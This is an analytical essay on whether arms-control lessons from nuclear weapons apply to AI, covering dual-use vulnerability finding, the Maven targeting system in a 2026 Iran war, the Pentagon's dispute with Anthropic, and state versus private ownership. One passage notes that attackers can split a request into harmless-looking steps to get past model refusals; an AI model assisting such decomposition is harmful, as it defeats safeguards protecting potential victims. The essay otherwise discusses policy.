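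Before the strikes of June 2025, Iran held an estimated 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent. The physicist John Holdren calculates in *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs* that a further 1,500 separative work units (SWU) could in theory have turned it into 283 kilograms at 93 per cent, enough for 11 to 14 weapons. He puts Iran's capacity at the time at 60,000 to 100,000 SWU a year, so this last step would have taken between five and nine days. The roughly 2,900 modern centrifuges that can fuel one large civilian power reactor could instead enrich uranium for some 15 to 30 bombs a year, depending on the design.

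Civilian and military uranium take similar effort to produce, but laboratories can tell them apart because their compositions differ greatly. The IAEA classes uranium enriched above 20 per cent as highly enriched, and around that level a nuclear explosive first becomes possible in theory. Dawn reported that environmental samples taken by inspectors at Iran's underground Fordow plant on 22 January 2023 contained particles enriched to as much as 83.7 per cent. Iran had declared nothing above 60 per cent and blamed "unintended fluctuations". The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2023) records that the agency accepted this explanation and found no sign that Iran had accumulated material above 60 per cent.

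Testing a uranium sample cannot establish what its owner intends to do with it. Iran openly enriched uranium to 60 per cent for years, and American submarines run on uranium pure enough for bombs. But everyone who argued about Iran's Fordow plant could refer to the same measured enrichment level.

### What an inspector could measure in a model

An AI equivalent of uranium enrichment level would be a number that rises as a model approaches military use and that civilian models could keep low without becoming much less useful. Inspectors would also need to be able to measure it without relying on the owner's word. Training compute does not meet these requirements because it tracks general ability, so a model trained to be an excellent tutor could exceed a compute limit as easily as one trained to be an excellent hacker.

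Examining a model's weights does not show whether its use is civilian or military. In a sample of uranium, the uranium-235 atoms that matter for a weapon are physically different from the rest, so their share can be measured. Most of the numbers in a model's weights contribute to many tasks, and no separate part of the file contains its military skill. The same file can produce a school timetable or a schedule of bombing sorties, depending on what the user types. Researchers can trace some concepts to patterns of activity inside a model, but finding the concept of a missile would not show a military purpose, because a model also needs that concept to teach history.

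Tests of what a model can do come closest to distinguishing civilian from military uses. They might work for a few skills. Hardly any civilian needs step-by-step help with a nerve agent, so a high score on that skill would look suspicious. A low score would be less reassuring because, as Hickey points out, states cannot be sure what a rival's model would do in a new setting or after fine-tuning on specific data. Uranium enriched to 4 per cent stays at 4 per cent until someone feeds it back into centrifuges, which takes an enrichment plant. Fine-tuning is cheap by comparison, and a state could do it after inspectors had left.

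### Finding flaws to repair and finding them to exploit

Civilian and military uses are hardest to tell apart in software security, because both require the same skills up to the last step. Someone has to find a flaw before anyone can repair it, and the surest way to prove that it matters is to exploit it. On CyberGym, an academic benchmark of finding vulnerabilities, models' scores rose from under 20 per cent at the start of 2025 to over 85 per cent in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). A government that saw a rival's models improve that much could not tell whether the rival meant to defend its own banks or attack another country's.

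One example comes from Project Glasswing, which Anthropic started in April 2026 to let selected organisations search important software for flaws with its Mythos model. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview built a working exploit for a flaw that would have let an attacker forge certificates, the digital documents by which a browser recognises a genuine website. The attacker could then have made a fake bank site look legitimate. The developers have since patched the flaw, but an attacker with the same model could have found it and not reported it.

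The two uses diverge once a flaw is found, and repairing it is slower than exploiting it. By Anthropic's count, it had disclosed 1,596 flaws in 281 open-source projects by 22 May, and the projects had patched 97 (Coopersmith 2026, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*). By 2 November, its dashboard listed 5,087 reports and 629 patches (Anthropic 2026). The patched share had doubled from 6 to 12 per cent, but the number of unpatched reports had tripled to about 4,460. Anthropic warns that the 3,225 reports it sent straight to the projects' maintainers (their volunteers and staff) may include false alarms, which need no patch.

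Critics judge the record more harshly. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, which is separate from the dashboard. Between early September and early November, the ledger gained 11,813 findings and 15 fixes. Maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had rejected 19 of 34 published reports and confirmed six, all of low severity. But KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that the ledger omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find in their own products and patch quietly. The true number of repairs is therefore higher than 217, and probably higher than 629, but outsiders cannot measure by how much.

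VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 catalogued flaws that it credits to Anthropic. This is weak evidence about how useful skill at finding flaws would be to an attacker, because Anthropic reports its findings privately and gives maintainers time to repair them, while an intelligence service would keep its findings secret.

Repairs are slow mostly because of the human work involved. By October, Anthropic had over 29,000 candidate flaws and had reviewed about 6,000 by hand. An attacker also has to check candidates, but can stop at the first one that works and doesn't have to persuade a maintainer. The same asymmetry applies to the 493 security issues that Claude found in 25 open-source projects, described in *Claude Finds 493 Security Issues in Open-Source Code* (Ticong, 2026). They included protections that had silently stopped working, and led to fixes in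 OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote machines. Anyone with the list of failed protections that maintainers use for repairs could also use it to choose targets.

Proofs of security properties look like a better candidate for a purely defensive use, but the AI models that can write them could still be used for attack or defense. Such a proof shows mathematically, in steps a computer can check, that a program can never do some forbidden thing, such as writing outside its own memory. An inspector could safely class a finished proof as defensive, since it helps an attacker only by showing where not to look. If every important program had one, the skill of finding flaws would lose much of its military value. But a model that can write the proof must be able to reason about how the program might fail, and the point where an attempted proof breaks down often leads to a real flaw.

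### Separating uses at the point of access

A developer that keeps its model weights private can sort users and requests, so it does not need to sort models into civilian and military. Hickey treats deployment as the stage at which company policy matters most, because the company decides who may use a model, on what conditions, and what happens when someone breaks the rules. Project Glasswing worked this way, starting with about 50 partners (Davison 2026, *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach*).

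Customer checks work best against criminals. A company can verify that a request comes from a bank's security team and turn away an anonymous account. The checks do much less against states, because a defence ministry is a lawful customer in its own country and will pass any identity check. They also matter less if equally good tools are available elsewhere, and they don't apply to open-weight models at all. The security writer Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, denies that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. If Schneier is right, restricting Mythos kept little from a determined attacker.

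Refusals work when a request has no legitimate use. But security staff ask models every day to find a memory error in a piece of code and show that it is exploitable, and an attacker can send the same request word for word. Refusing it to stop attackers would deny defenders help too. Attackers can also split a job into steps that each look harmless.

Civilian and military uses would be easiest to tell apart if models were specialised. Hickey argues that distinguishability falls as models become more general, so a model that could only read X-rays would give a foreign government little to suspect. Nuclear reactors are a precedent, because most run on fuel that can't be used in a bomb without further enrichment. But customers pay for general models, and a company that makes its X-ray model by fine-tuning a general one still has the general model, which could have military uses.

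Even where these measures work, only the company can tell the uses apart. An arms agreement requires a rival government to be able to do so too, and Beijing cannot check which customers Anthropic turns away, just as Washington cannot check DeepSeek's. To convince a rival, a company would have to show foreign inspectors its customer records and its users' conversations. The inspectors would then see the business of banks, hospitals and ministries all at once, which is a severe form of the dead zone's disclosure problem.

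Vaynman and Volpe suggest that for such technologies states should try to limit behaviour instead of capability. Hickey likewise recommends red lines for military competition and limits on particular weapon platforms, modelled on the 1987 treaty that banned a whole class of American and Soviet missiles. States can promise not to attack hospital networks, or to keep AI out of the decision to launch nuclear weapons, without anyone having to decide whether a model is civilian. The drawback, as Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge, is that other states can respond to a violation only after the damage is done.

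## Value from holding back and value from daily use

A promise to limit an activity is easier to keep when the activity has little daily value. No state has exploded a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, yet nine states still pay to keep them, because the weapons are useful to their owners without being detonated. An AI model gives its owner very little unless it is running, so a promise to limit its use would be harder to keep.

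### Why a bomb works without exploding

Many of the scientists who built the bomb saw it as a weapon for attackers. Oppenheimer thought surprise and terror were as much a part of it as its fissionable nuclei. In *Implications for Military Policy*, the strategist Bernard Brodie (1946) replied that the bomb favors attackers only if they need not fear retaliation. A state that destroys its enemy's cities a few hours before losing its own has won nothing that makes up for its losses. Retaliation doesn't have to be certain, as long as the attacker believes there is a good chance of it. A state's first task was therefore to make sure it could still strike back after an attack. The military's main purpose had been to win wars, Brodie wrote, but "from now on its chief purpose must be to avert them".

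Two decades later the economist Thomas Schelling, in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, distinguished brute force from the power to hurt. An army that seizes a hill uses brute force, and it must be stronger than the defenders. The power to hurt influences the other side's choices. The Soviet Union could not have occupied Chicago, but it could destroy the city, and Americans had to take that into account. People change their behaviour to avoid pain still to come, so a threat that has to be carried out has already failed. Opposing armies can cancel each other out, but one side's power to hurt does not shrink because the other side can hurt it too. For a threat to work, the victim must know what the threatener wants and believe that giving in will bring relief.

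Fear of retaliation only partly explains why states have held back from using nuclear weapons. The United States in Vietnam and the Soviet Union in Afghanistan both accepted failure against enemies without nuclear weapons rather than use their own. Tannenwald (1999), in *The Nuclear Taboo*, attributes part of this restraint to a taboo, a shared belief that using nuclear weapons first is wrong and dangerous. Realists, who explain what states do by power and interest, point instead to practical reasons such as a shortage of bombs or fear of the long-term consequences. Tannenwald does not claim that the taboo explains most of the restraint. But it helps explain why China, North Vietnam, Argentina and Iraq all attacked the forces of nuclear states, which is puzzling under deterrence theory. They may have expected those states not to use their bombs.

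On an ordinary day, a nuclear state gives up almost nothing through this restraint, because a missile that stays in its silo deters as well as it did the day before. The weapons themselves are expensive. In Ehrlich's film *An Ordinary Insanity*, Daniel Ellsberg, a former American nuclear war planner, cites an estimate of $1.7 trillion for renewing the American arsenal. But the United States would pay that whether or not it ever fired a weapon. Restraint becomes a sacrifice only in the rare case that a nuclear state is losing a war.

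### The price of not running a model

Most of what AI does for a state is closer to brute force in Schelling's sense. It translates intercepted messages, finds flaws in software and picks out missile launchers in satellite images. A model has to be running to do any of this work, and rivals can do the same work, so much of the advantage comes from doing it faster or better than they do.

A stored model also becomes outdated quickly. The United States stopped mass-producing the plutonium cores of its warheads in 1989 and still relies on those made by then. Scores on Epoch AI's index have recently risen by about 14 points a year, so a developer that shelved a model with a five-point lead for six months would release it about two points behind.

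Figures from the American armed forces give some idea of how many more staff they would need without AI. Their Maven Smart System, built mainly by the data company Palantir, puts satellite images, drone video, radar and intercepted signals on one map. Image-recognition models mark possible targets, and the software suggests which unit could strike them. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes exercises in 2023 and 2024 in which an Army corps used Maven to match the best targeting team of the 2003 Iraq war with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000. The comparison somewhat overstates Maven's advantage, because the corps was not under enemy fire during the exercises.

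The loss from holding back a system grows as more people come to depend on it. Maven reportedly had over 20,000 users in May 2025, and Palantir claims that the number doubles every six months, which implies roughly 80,000 a year later and 160,000 by November 2026. On those figures, if the Pentagon had frozen adoption in May 2025, it would have given up seven of every eight users by November 2026. Its 2027 budget request includes $2.3 billion for Maven and a companion system. Its willingness to pay that much sets a rough minimum for what it thinks it would lose without them.

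Those who abstain from using AI also miss the chance to learn from using it. Maven's analysts check the image models' labels, and every correction shows where the software goes wrong. According to CSIS, performance has improved dramatically since the exercises. But use can also help others understand or copy a system. Reporting on the war in Iran has helped outsiders work out how Maven operates, and a company that sells access to a model gives rivals outputs they can use to distil it.

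A 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic tested how much is lost by restricting the use of AI. Anthropic's Claude was the language model inside Maven, and the company's terms ruled out mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon demanded permission for "any lawful use". When Anthropic refused, the Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months. Anthropic went to court. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, admitted that the department had depended on a single AI vendor and could not easily switch.

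The department looked for other suppliers instead of giving up language models. SpaceX, OpenAI and Google agreed to provide theirs on classified networks. *Trump Admin Admits to Using Grok to Bomb Iran* (Akram-Boshar, 2026) quotes a June court filing in which the Pentagon's chief AI officer declared that a version of Grok, the model from Elon Musk's xAI, was running in Maven for purposes "including targeting". Anthropic's restraint put its military business at risk and did not stop the armed forces from using AI.

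### The war on Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which CSIS calls a tenfold increase on what was possible before Maven. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that the White House counted over 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. Al-Monitor (2026) cites an estimate that the campaign settled at 300 to 500 targets a day after three weeks. It is hard to judge from outside how much of this pace came from AI, because the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance and the pace also depends on the supply of aircraft and missiles.

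The strikes have not ended the war. In late November, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) described Iran as still attacking American forces and the few tankers that braved the Strait of Hormuz. In July the American commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, had reportedly told Washington that the list of targets was mostly exhausted. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment blames leaders who confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory. Schelling's distinction helps explain the result, because brute force can achieve only what needs no cooperation from the enemy. Maven can help destroy a missile launcher, but tankers will be safe in the strait only when Iran decides to stop shooting or can no longer shoot.

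On the first day an American strike hit a girls' primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Klare puts the dead at over 170, O'Connor at 156, including 120 children. Accounts of what went wrong also differ:

- A preliminary American assessment found that maps still failed to show that the building, once part of a military base, had become a school. It had entered an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. Officials told *The New York Times* in March that the cause was probably human error and not new technology.
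- IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) describes an unreleased Pentagon review that reportedly named old intelligence, cuts to the staff who work on preventing civilian harm, and reliance on Palantir's system.
- EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) repeats a Bloomberg report that Maven recommended the site. David Petraeus, a retired general, believes that a person made the final decision.

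These accounts are compatible, since a person can approve a recommendation that a machine based on an old map. But the Pentagon had not published its findings by 26 November, and Maven combines databases, image recognition and language models, so it is unclear which part failed, if any did.

### Threats as a kind of use

Ellsberg (1981) argued in *Introduction to Protest and Survive* that nuclear weapons have been used since Nagasaki, in the way that a gun is used when its owner points it at someone's head, whether or not he pulls the trigger. He listed twelve such uses, including the bombers that President Truman sent to Europe during the Berlin blockade, President Eisenhower's secret threats against China in 1953 and President Carter's warnings over the Persian Gulf in 1980. A later book raised the count to 25, according to the magazine Undark.

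The list doesn't prove that the threats worked, and Ellsberg didn't say it did. He cared about what presidents believed, and they believed threats had succeeded. He also noted that almost all the apparent successes came while the United States had an overwhelming lead. During the Berlin crisis of 1961, for example, the Soviet Union had four intercontinental missiles.

Much of Ellsberg's dispute with Tannenwald is over the word "use." She counts only dropping or launching a weapon as use, and grants that states rely on nuclear weapons in other ways, including threats. Both accept that a bomb can serve its owner without exploding, so the contrast with AI still holds. But Ellsberg's evidence changes what counts as restraint. A promise never to use nuclear weapons first would have taken away threats that presidents relied on, which in his view is why each of them refused to make it. States give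 up little through nuclear restraint only if they can still make nuclear threats. A promise not to run AI models resembles the promise that presidents refused, because it too gives up what the owner actually uses.

### AI held in reserve

AI developers also hold models back, either by not releasing them or by restricting who may use them, as Anthropic did with Mythos. But the developer may still use such a model for its own research, or selected partners may use it to find software flaws, as in Project Glasswing. The head start this gives them lasts only until another developer sells an equally good tool.

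Undisclosed software flaws come closer to a nuclear stockpile. An intelligence service can keep one secret for years and exploit it when it needs to. But it is hard to threaten an opponent with such a flaw, because an opponent who learns which program is vulnerable can repair it, and one who hears only a vague threat may not believe it. Someone else may also find or steal the flaw. The US National Security Agency kept secret a flaw in Microsoft Windows, which thieves published in April 2017. Microsoft had released a fix the month before, but in May the WannaCry attack used the flaw to disrupt British hospitals that had not installed the fix.

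AI should shorten the useful life of these hoards, since defenders can now search the same programs with the same tools. Slow repairs lengthen it, because a flaw that defenders have found but not yet patched stays open to anyone who finds it independently. AI capability can therefore be held in reserve, but most of it loses its value quickly and is hard to display, whereas a nuclear arsenal lasts for decades and every rival knows it exists.

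### Whether a narrower taboo could form

A taboo on AI as a whole has no chance of forming. Nine governments decide whether to fire nuclear weapons, while more than a billion people use AI. They are unlikely to come to see using it as unthinkable when it helps them with everyday tasks such as writing letters.

The history of nuclear weapons is a reason not to rule out taboos on particular uses of AI. American officials of the 1950s expected nuclear weapons to become ordinary. Admiral Arthur Radford, who chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff, predicted in 1956 that the world would accept their use as soon as people could get hold of them. *Stigmatizing the Bomb* (Tannenwald 2005) traces how peace movements, the United Nations and states without nuclear weapons built the taboo over Washington's objections. Taboos on some uses of AI could likewise form even though the Pentagon insists on being free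 to use AI for any lawful purpose.

A taboo on AI could not take the same form as the nuclear taboo. Military officers had argued that technology is neutral and that the morality of a weapon depends on how people use it. Their opponents won by condemning every nuclear weapon, regardless of size or target, which drew a clear line between nuclear weapons and all others. For AI, the line would have to separate uses of the same tool. Chemical weapons are a better precedent. Waterworks use chlorine every day, but armies that release it in battle break a treaty that defines chemical weapons by their purpose. Price and Tannenwald argue in *Norms and Deterrence* that fear of retaliation does not adequately explain the non-use of chemical weapons, and that norms contributed to it. This taboo took hold after armies had used gas on a huge scale in the First World War, so 13,000 AI-assisted strikes do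 not rule out a similar taboo for AI.

A taboo on fully autonomous weapons is difficult to enforce because wounds don't show whether a person or a program chose the target, whereas doctors can recognise a gas attack from the victims' symptoms. Nine months after Minab, outsiders still could not say what part AI had played. Such a taboo might also shield other weapons from criticism. Tannenwald observes that condemning one class of weapon can do this, as the nuclear taboo may have done for conventional bombing. If people come to abhor weapons that kill without human approval, a system in which an officer approves hundreds of targets a day may look acceptable by comparison, even if the officer has no time to check them.

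The best candidate is a taboo on letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons. States would give up little by observing it, because launching nuclear weapons is not part of any state's daily operations, and it could build on the dread people already have of these weapons. The Modern War Institute notes that Washington and Beijing have each committed more than once to tight human control over nuclear decisions. Russia has been more ambiguous and reportedly still maintains Perimeter, a semi-automated Soviet system for retaliating if an attack cuts off the leadership. North Korea announced in 2022 that it would strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangered its nuclear command. Herbert Lin of Stanford points out that even commitments to human control are often unclear about whether they cover the early-warning assessments and targeting advice on which the person in charge would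 rely.

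## Companies as builders in place of states

When a president threatens to use a weapon or promises not to, other governments assume that the president controls it. They can assume this about nuclear weapons because states own them. But companies own the leading AI models, so a government that wants to use an AI capability, or bargain it away, may first have to persuade companies in its own country.

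### Who owned the bomb

The US Army directed the Manhattan Project, but private companies built and ran most of its plants. DuPont built and operated the plutonium reactors at Hanford, in Washington State. At Oak Ridge, in Tennessee, a subsidiary of Eastman Kodak ran one uranium enrichment plant and Union Carbide another. The University of California managed the Los Alamos laboratory. DuPont did not want a reputation as a war profiteer, so it worked for its costs plus a fee of one dollar and gave up its claim to any patents. The government owned the plants, the fissile material and the bombs, so it kept the plutonium when General Electric took over Hanford from DuPont in 1946.

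The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 turned this wartime arrangement into a legal monopoly. It created a civilian Atomic Energy Commission, which owned all fissile material in the country and nearly every plant that could produce it. The Act also defined "restricted data", which covers how to make or use atomic weapons, produce fissile material or generate power from it. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because it is secret from the moment it exists, even if a private scientist works it out at home, and stays secret until officials decide to release it.

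Congress let companies back into the nuclear industry in 1954, when it allowed them to build and run power reactors under licence with fuel that the government still owned. In 1964 it allowed them to own the fuel too. Contractors still run the American weapons laboratories, but the government has always kept ownership of the weapons.

### Who owns frontier models

In 2023 companies around the world built 51 notable machine-learning models and governments built two, according to Klyman and Piliero. Private investors, some of them foreign, pay for most of the training. For example, MGX, an investment company backed by Abu Dhabi, owns part of OpenAI. The companies' customers are also spread across the world.

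AI companies also draw their staff from different countries. The think tank MacroPolo found that in 2022 slightly more of the top AI researchers at American institutions had taken their first degree in China than in the United States. The Manhattan Project also depended on foreigners, including Enrico Fermi, Hans Bethe and a British team, but it kept them under guard. The Modern War Institute describes the American and Soviet bomb scientists as working in "monastic, state-imposed isolation", whereas an AI researcher can resign and join a competitor.

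Companies did much of the work on both nuclear weapons and advanced AI, and governments paid for much of the early research on neural networks, so the contrast in ownership is only partial. But the state is left with different things if a company withdraws. The government lost an experienced operator when DuPont left, whereas the Pentagon had to start replacing the model itself after its dispute with Anthropic in early 2026.

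A government that owns a weapon knows what it has, decides when to use it, can promise a rival that it will hold back, and can keep the details secret. Strategists count on these abilities. When companies own the AI systems instead, a government can try to get the same abilities through contracts, licences, compulsory powers or, at the extreme, nationalisation.

### Knowing what exists

Government ownership of the bomb did not automatically keep presidents informed. In April 1947 David Lilienthal, the first chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, had to tell President Truman that the United States had only a few atomic bombs and that none was assembled. But the commission could find this out by sending its own people to look. To learn about an unreleased AI model, officials depend largely on what the developer tells them.

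Washington has used compulsory powers to get this information before. In 2023 President Biden invoked the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, to make developers report training runs above 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and the states have since gone further than Congress:

- California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. It also protects whistleblowers. Developers must send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, so the law reaches some systems that the public has never seen.
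- New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers, a trade publication, reports that it gives developers with annual revenue above $500 million only 72 hours to report an incident, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.
- Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028.

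The operator of an American nuclear power station must notify the federal regulator within an hour of declaring an emergency. Even New York gives AI companies longer to report an incident, though they may take days to realise that anything has happened. A bigger weakness for strategy is that California's incident reports go to its Office of Emergency Services, which has no part in dealing with Beijing. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws.

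The federal arrangements are voluntary. In August 2026 the large developers agreed to a framework for government review of frontier models, but the administration has kept the framework's text private (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*). On 29 September executives of six companies signed a White House accord that creates no legal duties. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists its four layers of control: monitoring during training and deployment, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board.

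Trump then set up the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to carry out the accord. Its chairman is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and it answers to the president and the White House chief of staff, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Its charter, adopted on 15 October, gave it 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, quotes its leaders warning companies that "delayed notification" will not be tolerated, but notes that the group discussed no new laws or rules at its first meeting. On 3 December the task force and the companies set deadlines for four of the accord's goals. The companies are to hire outside auditors by the end of December, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force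 Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026).

Emil Michael of the Pentagon is building the reporting system, so Anthropic is supposed to send early warnings of its own failures to a department it is fighting in court. That gives it a reason to report as little as it can. A legal duty to report, with penalties, would help, and nothing about AI prevents Congress from creating one. Of the four abilities, knowledge is the easiest for a government to recover without ownership, as bank examiners and reactor inspectors already do.

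### Deciding how to use it

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over the term "any lawful use" began with a $200 million contract signed in July 2025. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), citing the court's opinion, reports that on 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to accept the term. By 6 March, he had declared Claude a supply-chain risk and the department had ordered its removal.

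Hegseth had used two different laws to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, so Anthropic sued in two courts, which reached opposite rulings. In August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation as "unlawful retaliation", as Kelley (2026) reports in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. She also blocked Trump's government-wide ban on Claude and an order forbidding military contractors to do any business with Anthropic. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation two to one. According to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority took seriously the prospect that "overly constrained" models could shut down during an operation.

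Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to reconsider. It argued, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, that the ruling exposes companies to punishment for refusing what the Pentagon wants. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to hear the case, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that had favoured the executive.

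The Pentagon's main power over a company with customers everywhere is to scare those customers away, since the company can afford to lose the Pentagon's own business. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, many times the value of the contract. Lin's ruling removed the broadest form of that threat, and the appeals court left the Pentagon free to bar Claude from its own systems and from its contractors' work for it.

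Even a complete victory in court would not let the Pentagon use Claude on its own terms. The Pentagon was able to buy elsewhere because other companies were willing to sell. If only one company had the capability the government needed, and that company refused, the government would have to compel it. The Defense Production Act allows the president to make companies accept government orders and fill them first. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in February that the Pentagon had threatened to use the Act to force the company to remove Claude's safeguards. The Act clearly covers a factory that already makes what the army wants, but no court has decided whether the government can use it to make a company retrain a model to do what the company has trained it to refuse.

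An AI model can come with terms of use, and its developer's choices still shape its behavior after delivery, whereas the plutonium DuPont produced had no such terms and behaved the same way for every owner. A government that held the weights could retrain the model, so for controlling the model's behavior, holding the weights matters more than owning the company.

Companies also decide when the public gets a new model, a power that Gibbons compares to the American president's sole authority to launch nuclear weapons. A licensing law could move that decision to a regulator, as drug laws do for new medicines.

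### Promising restraint to a rival

In 1963 President Kennedy could promise Moscow that the United States would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, because no American company had nuclear weapons. A president who promised Beijing today that American laboratories would train no model above a certain size for a year might not be able to keep the promise, because no law clearly lets the president order this and the companies could sue. Trump calls the September accord "morally binding", which would not reassure a government that expects its rival to cheat.

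The administration would also have to resolve its internal disagreements. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) describes the task force's job as reconciling "fiercely divided" factions in the Cabinet. Officials were also divided over nuclear policy, but the president already controlled the weapons they were arguing about.

States have nevertheless made credible promises about technology they do not own. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 makes each government responsible for its companies' activities in space and requires it to authorise and supervise them. Klyman and Piliero recommend the same rule for AI because it would give governments a reason to restrain their firms. SpaceX is a private company, but it launches under federal licences, so it does not weaken the American promise to keep nuclear weapons out of orbit. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have gone further by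 passing laws that require private chemical plants to admit international inspectors.

A promise about AI, then, lacks the backing of a law that allows an agency to refuse or stop a training run. The administration is considering something weaker. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that Clayton may let the industry set up its own regulatory body. Clayton used to run the Securities and Exchange Commission, which supervises a body of this kind for American stockbrokers. Brokers obey that body because federal law generally requires them to join it if they want to trade with the public. Without a similar law for AI, a developer could leave the industry's body, and a foreign government would know that.

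### Keeping secrets

The government's legal power to keep information secret is much weaker for AI than for nuclear weapons. Outside the nuclear field, the government may classify only information that it owns, controls, or produces, or that others produce for it, so it can't classify a training method that a company discovers with its own money. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets officials impose secrecy orders on private patent applications, but it doesn't cover inventions that a company never tries to patent.

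Companies guard their methods because competitors would copy them, but their interest in secrecy only partly overlaps with the state's. A company may publish a result to attract talented staff, or release a model's weights to win users, when an intelligence agency would rather it did neither. Export controls can close part of this gap, since American law can treat sharing controlled technology with a foreign employee as an export to that person's country. But laboratories employ many foreign researchers, and applying the rule strictly would mean losing some of the people who develop the methods it protects.

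Congress could declare some AI research "born secret", but the nuclear precedent is not encouraging. In 1979 the government got a court order to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works, but dropped the case six months later after others had published similar material. The rule also held back civilian nuclear power until Congress loosened it in 1954. That was tolerable when hardly anyone had a use for a reactor, but methods for training AI matter to a far larger share of the economy, and researchers in many countries already know most of them.

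### What nationalisation would add

Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, argues that AI is a weapon of mass destruction and too dangerous to leave to oligarchs. Adam Thierer disagrees in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), observing that every big change in communications technology has led to calls for central control. Ackerman's argument works only if AI resembles a weapon in the ways that justify state ownership, while Thierer's works only if AI is, like the telephone or the internet, safe to leave alone.

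An American president could not simply seize the leading AI companies. When Truman seized the steel mills in 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled that he needed authority from Congress. The Constitution also requires the government to pay fair compensation for property it takes, which for these companies would cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

If the US government took over an AI company, it would own the weights and could read every test result. It could use the models as it liked, and stop training them if it had promised to. Keeping the models at the frontier would be harder, because many of the chips sit in data centres that belong to other companies, researchers could leave, and foreign customers might not want to send their data to a company owned by the US government. Since a model falls behind within months, the government could lose much of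 what it had paid for if the takeover drove away the staff.

Politicians have talked more about the government taking a share. Trump said in June that it might take stakes in the leading AI companies, and Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes* (2026) notes that Senator Bernie Sanders wants to go further. In July Sam Altman was reportedly proposing that the companies give five per cent of their shares to American public funds, according to Moon's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (2026). An ordinary five per cent holding would bring in money but very little control. However, when a Chinese state investor took one per cent of ByteDance's main subsidiary in China in 2021, it also got one of the three board seats.

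### How China differs

Many of China's leading developers are also private companies. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, and Alibaba's shares trade in New York and Hong Kong. The Communist Party has ways to direct them without owning them. A 2017 law requires every organisation and citizen to help the intelligence services, large private firms have party committees, and public chatbots have to pass a security review. Under a policy called military-civil fusion, the party also tries to get civilian technology to the army. A Chinese company that wanted to keep its model out of autonomous weapons could not expect a judge to side with it against the army.

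Beijing is therefore closer than Washington to the position of a state that owns its weapons when it decides how to use AI or promises restraint. The two governments differ less in what they know about AI and what they can keep secret. Party officials still depend on engineers to tell them what a model can do, and DeepSeek has published its weights for anyone to download, including Americans. Chinese officials may also doubt that American companies are as independent as they look, after watching the Pentagon punish one for refusing a demand.

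### Whether private ownership will last

Private companies own frontier AI partly because the technology is useful to almost everyone, so investors will pay to develop it. A nuclear bomb, by contrast, has no lawful buyer except a state. If AI had no customers, governments would probably have built the first frontier models, or nobody would have.

The remaining reason that companies rather than states build advanced AI is political choice. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion by the end of 1945, a little under one per cent of a single year's American output. The same share today would be more than $250 billion, enough for a very large state laboratory. Ownership has also moved between states and private companies in related fields. In the United States, civilian reactors and much of rocketry passed from a state monopoly to private companies, while the French state took full ownership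 of EDF, the country's main nuclear operator, in 2023.

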